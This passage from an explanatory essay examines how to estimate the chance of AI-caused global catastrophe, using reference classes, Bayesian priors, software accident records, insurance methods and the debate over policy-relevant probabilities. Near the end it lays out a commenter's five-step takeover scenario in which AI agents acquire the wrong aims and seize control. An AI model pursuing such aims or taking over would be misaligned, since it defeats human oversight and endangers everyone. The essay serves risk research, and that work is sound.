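The figure of 67 per cent is the share of large-animal genera (groups of related species) that died out soon after humans arrived. Humans belong to one of four genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other three. Counting the same extinctions but averaging over all four genera reduces the figure to 17 per cent, and averaging over all 72 primate genera reduces it to 0.9 per cent.

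Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the reference classes are interpreted and combined. Even with the same classes and weights, the arithmetic mean is about 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean about 0.03 per cent, because a geometric mean gives a single large estimate less influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 is about 5 per cent, while their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent.

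### No estimate based on control software

None of the six classes covers control software, and Freitas-Groff expected to have missed some. A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no probability of AI catastrophe calculated from control software accidents.

Researchers have few methods for estimating the probability of AI failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative. The European Union's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but experts don't agree on what those are. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can multiply failure probabilities along a fault tree because they can list most of the ways a plant or aircraft fails, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system.

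Past incidents could supply some of the inputs to a risk model, but incident reports often don't specify what the AI contributed, and sources differ on the damage. These problems also make it hard to check a model against past incidents. Jackson and colleagues were mainly concerned with people misusing AI, so they had less reason to look at accidents caused by control software.

The closest thing to such an estimate is Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors*, a web page with suggested failure rates for different kinds of software. It suggests 0.01 per cent per use for well-tested conventional code. For AI agents, it suggests 20 per cent for accidents and about 14 per cent for deliberate misbehaviour. The formula behind the 20 per cent is equivalent to having observed 15 failures in 75 runs, but the page cites no such runs and describes most of its figures as extrapolations. The rates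 also cover failures of any kind, most of which would harm nobody.

### A rate for something that has never happened

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. The count is correct, but it is a poor estimate of the probability, since the failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had never occurred on Ariane 4 either. A forecaster who starts at exactly zero can never raise that estimate, because Bayesian updating multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence.

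For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff used a standard method that avoids starting at zero:

1. Let p be the unknown chance that a single case ends in catastrophe. Before looking at any cases, describe the possible values of p with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(−1/2), which favours values near 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.5.
2. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them all end without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ.
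3. Multiply the two. The result is proportional to p^(−1/2)(1 − p)^(n − 1/2), which is a Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) distribution.
4. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the estimated chance of catastrophe in the next case is 0.5/(n + 1).

Ten cases without a catastrophe give an estimate of about 4.5 per cent, and 100 cases give about 0.5 per cent. Freitas-Groff obtained almost exactly these figures from a single timeline of inventions by changing only whether related inventions counted as one case or several. For the first ten years after a threatening invention, the estimate was 4.5 per cent when the threatening inventions were sorted into about ten categories, and 0.5 per cent when around 90 of them were counted individually.

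The same choice arises with control software. None of its accidents caused a global catastrophe, so a forecaster could count any of the following as cases:

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Estimated chance of global catastrophe in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four main accidents or series of accidents | 4 | 10 per cent |
| Each incident on Prokop's aerospace list | 55 | 0.9 per cent |
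| Each flight with the A330 software that failed in Taipei | 8.7 million | 1 in 17 million |

These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, partly because some are chances per flight and others are chances per technology, and a technology's total risk depends on how often people use it. But correcting for use exposes a worse problem, which is that the calculation ignores what the system can physically do. Under the same starting assumption, if n cases have passed without a catastrophe, the chance that the next m will too is about √(n/(n + m)) when n is large. For another 8.7 million A330 flights, that is 71 per cent, which leaves a 29 per cent chance of at least one global catastrophe. That figure is not believable, because an airliner's flight computers have no way to cause a global catastrophe.

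The starting distribution also affects the estimate, though less than the count does. A flat distribution, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives 1/(n + 2). After ten cases this is 8.3 per cent instead of 4.5. Littlewood and Strigini applied the same rule to developers' track records. Freitas-Groff expected this method's extinction estimates to be too high, because they start from an even chance and leave out other evidence, such as how long humans have already survived.

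The estimate is also the middle of a wide range. Freitas-Groff calculated the highest value of p that would leave a 1 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe. It is 37 per cent with ten categories of invention and 5 per cent with about 90 individual inventions.

### From a serious fault to a global catastrophe

Accidents caused by control software are more useful if the forecaster splits the probability into two parts:

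chance of catastrophe = chance of a serious undiscovered fault × chance that such a fault causes a global catastrophe

The software accident record gives a forecaster good reason not to assume that a complex new system is free of serious undiscovered faults just because it has passed its tests. It does not provide a percentage for the chance of such a fault, because it lacks representative cases and measures of exposure.

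The record is much weaker evidence about whether a serious fault would cause a global catastrophe. A Therac-25 could overdose only the patient on its table. An airliner can kill the people aboard and some on the ground, and a trading firm can bankrupt itself and disrupt a market. These limits came from what the software controlled, so the absence of a global catastrophe in the record doesn't show that faults in other systems would do equally limited harm.

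If the chance of a serious fault is 30 per cent and one such fault in ten causes a global catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent. If only one such fault in a million does, the chance is 3 in 10 million. Raising the chance of a serious fault from 30 to 90 per cent would only triple either figure, so better data on software faults would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

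Freitas-Groff's figures for defective products show the same thing. About 0.33 per cent of car components in use had been recalled for a defect that could kill. Freitas-Groff guessed that such a component has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its owner, which gives about 3 deaths per billion components. That guess, which did not come from the recall data, made the result a million times smaller. Freitas-Groff regarded the recall rates as upper limits on the chance of an extinction-level defect, since a defect that kills everyone must be far worse than one that kills a driver. But Freitas-Groff also gave some weight to the view that any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic, in which case the estimate would stay at 0.33 per cent.

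One way to replace the guess is to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts this method for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's energy to how often such impacts happen and how much damage they do. Freitas-Groff tried something similar for AI by fitting statistical curves to the number of deaths per incident in the AI Incident Database and extending them to 8 billion deaths. Most curves gave a probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for very large events, gave between 5 in a billion and 13 in a million, depending on whether the count included indirect deaths and people who suffered repression. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff called the estimates very tenuous.

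Extrapolating from software accidents would be no easier. The deadliest crash among the four main cases killed 189 people, so the curve would have to extend to a death toll about 40 million times as large, without a physical law to base the extrapolation on.

Insurers also separate how often losses occur from how large they are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to advanced AI and warns against the "Lucretius problem", the assumption that nothing worse than the past can happen. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never occurred, while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material across Atlanta.

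The proposal would at least make forecasters describe how a fault becomes a catastrophe. But the Atlanta exercise specified the explosive, the wind and the street corner, and the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered. For an AI disaster, the underwriters would have to judge much more of the scenario themselves.

Shared faults affect both the probability and the size of an AI disaster. If 100 AI systems each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically, the chance that at least one does is 9.5 per cent. If all 100 run the same model and share every fault and trigger, the chance stays at 0.1 per cent, but they all fail together. Freitas-Groff found that counting every AI company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk raised the extinction estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, and acknowledged that independence was unrealistic. The record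 of common-cause failures in software supports that caution about independence, and suggests that a forecaster who corrects for shared faults should count fewer separate chances of a disaster and also expect a larger one.

### The objection that no class is suitable

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for extinction from AI. They point out that such extinction has no reference class and, unlike an asteroid impact, no theory from which to calculate a probability. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

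A good track record would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks for an entire career, and nobody could prove it from the scores.

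They object to basing public policy on these numbers, not to forecasting as research. A government should be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and a guess presented as a percentage doesn't justify them.

Some readers of the essay objected that refusing to give a probability does not remove the need for one. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it (now called AI as Normal Technology), Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay has no basis for confidence that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or would make extinction more likely. Another commenter there argued that any decision about priorities implies a view of how likely each risk is, whether or not anyone states it.

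A stated estimate is easier to criticise. One commenter broke the risk of an AI takeover into five steps:

- People build AI with general human-level abilities (95 per cent).
- They build powerful agents before it becomes easy to give AI the right aims (65 per cent).
- Some of those agents end up with the wrong aims (20 per cent).
- Those agents are able to take over (50 per cent).
- No well-behaved AI stops them (15 per cent).

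Multiplying these five numbers gives about 0.9 per cent. All five are guesses, but listing them, instead of just saying that the risk is low, let another reader dispute the steps individually and lets anyone see what a change would do. For example, raising the chance of the wrong aims from 20 to 60 per cent increases the result to 2.8 per cent.

The reply is persuasive as long as people report the assumptions along with the number. AECL's figures for the Therac-25 were also stated estimates, but AECL did not justify them. A forecaster who reports 4.5 per cent without mentioning the ten categories and the even chance at the start would make a similar mistake.

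How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that regards superhuman AI as an extinction threat, notes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance, or 0.37 per cent, of killing the crew on a single mission. Someone who applied that limit to AI would reject the risk whether the estimate was 4.5 or 0.5 per cent, but would accept it at 1 in 17 million. Astronauts volunteer, so the limit for everyone else should presumably be much lower.

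Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Englander agrees but thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high. To apply either test, a government has to decide how high a risk to plan for, and it cannot derive that upper limit from the losses in past software accidents.
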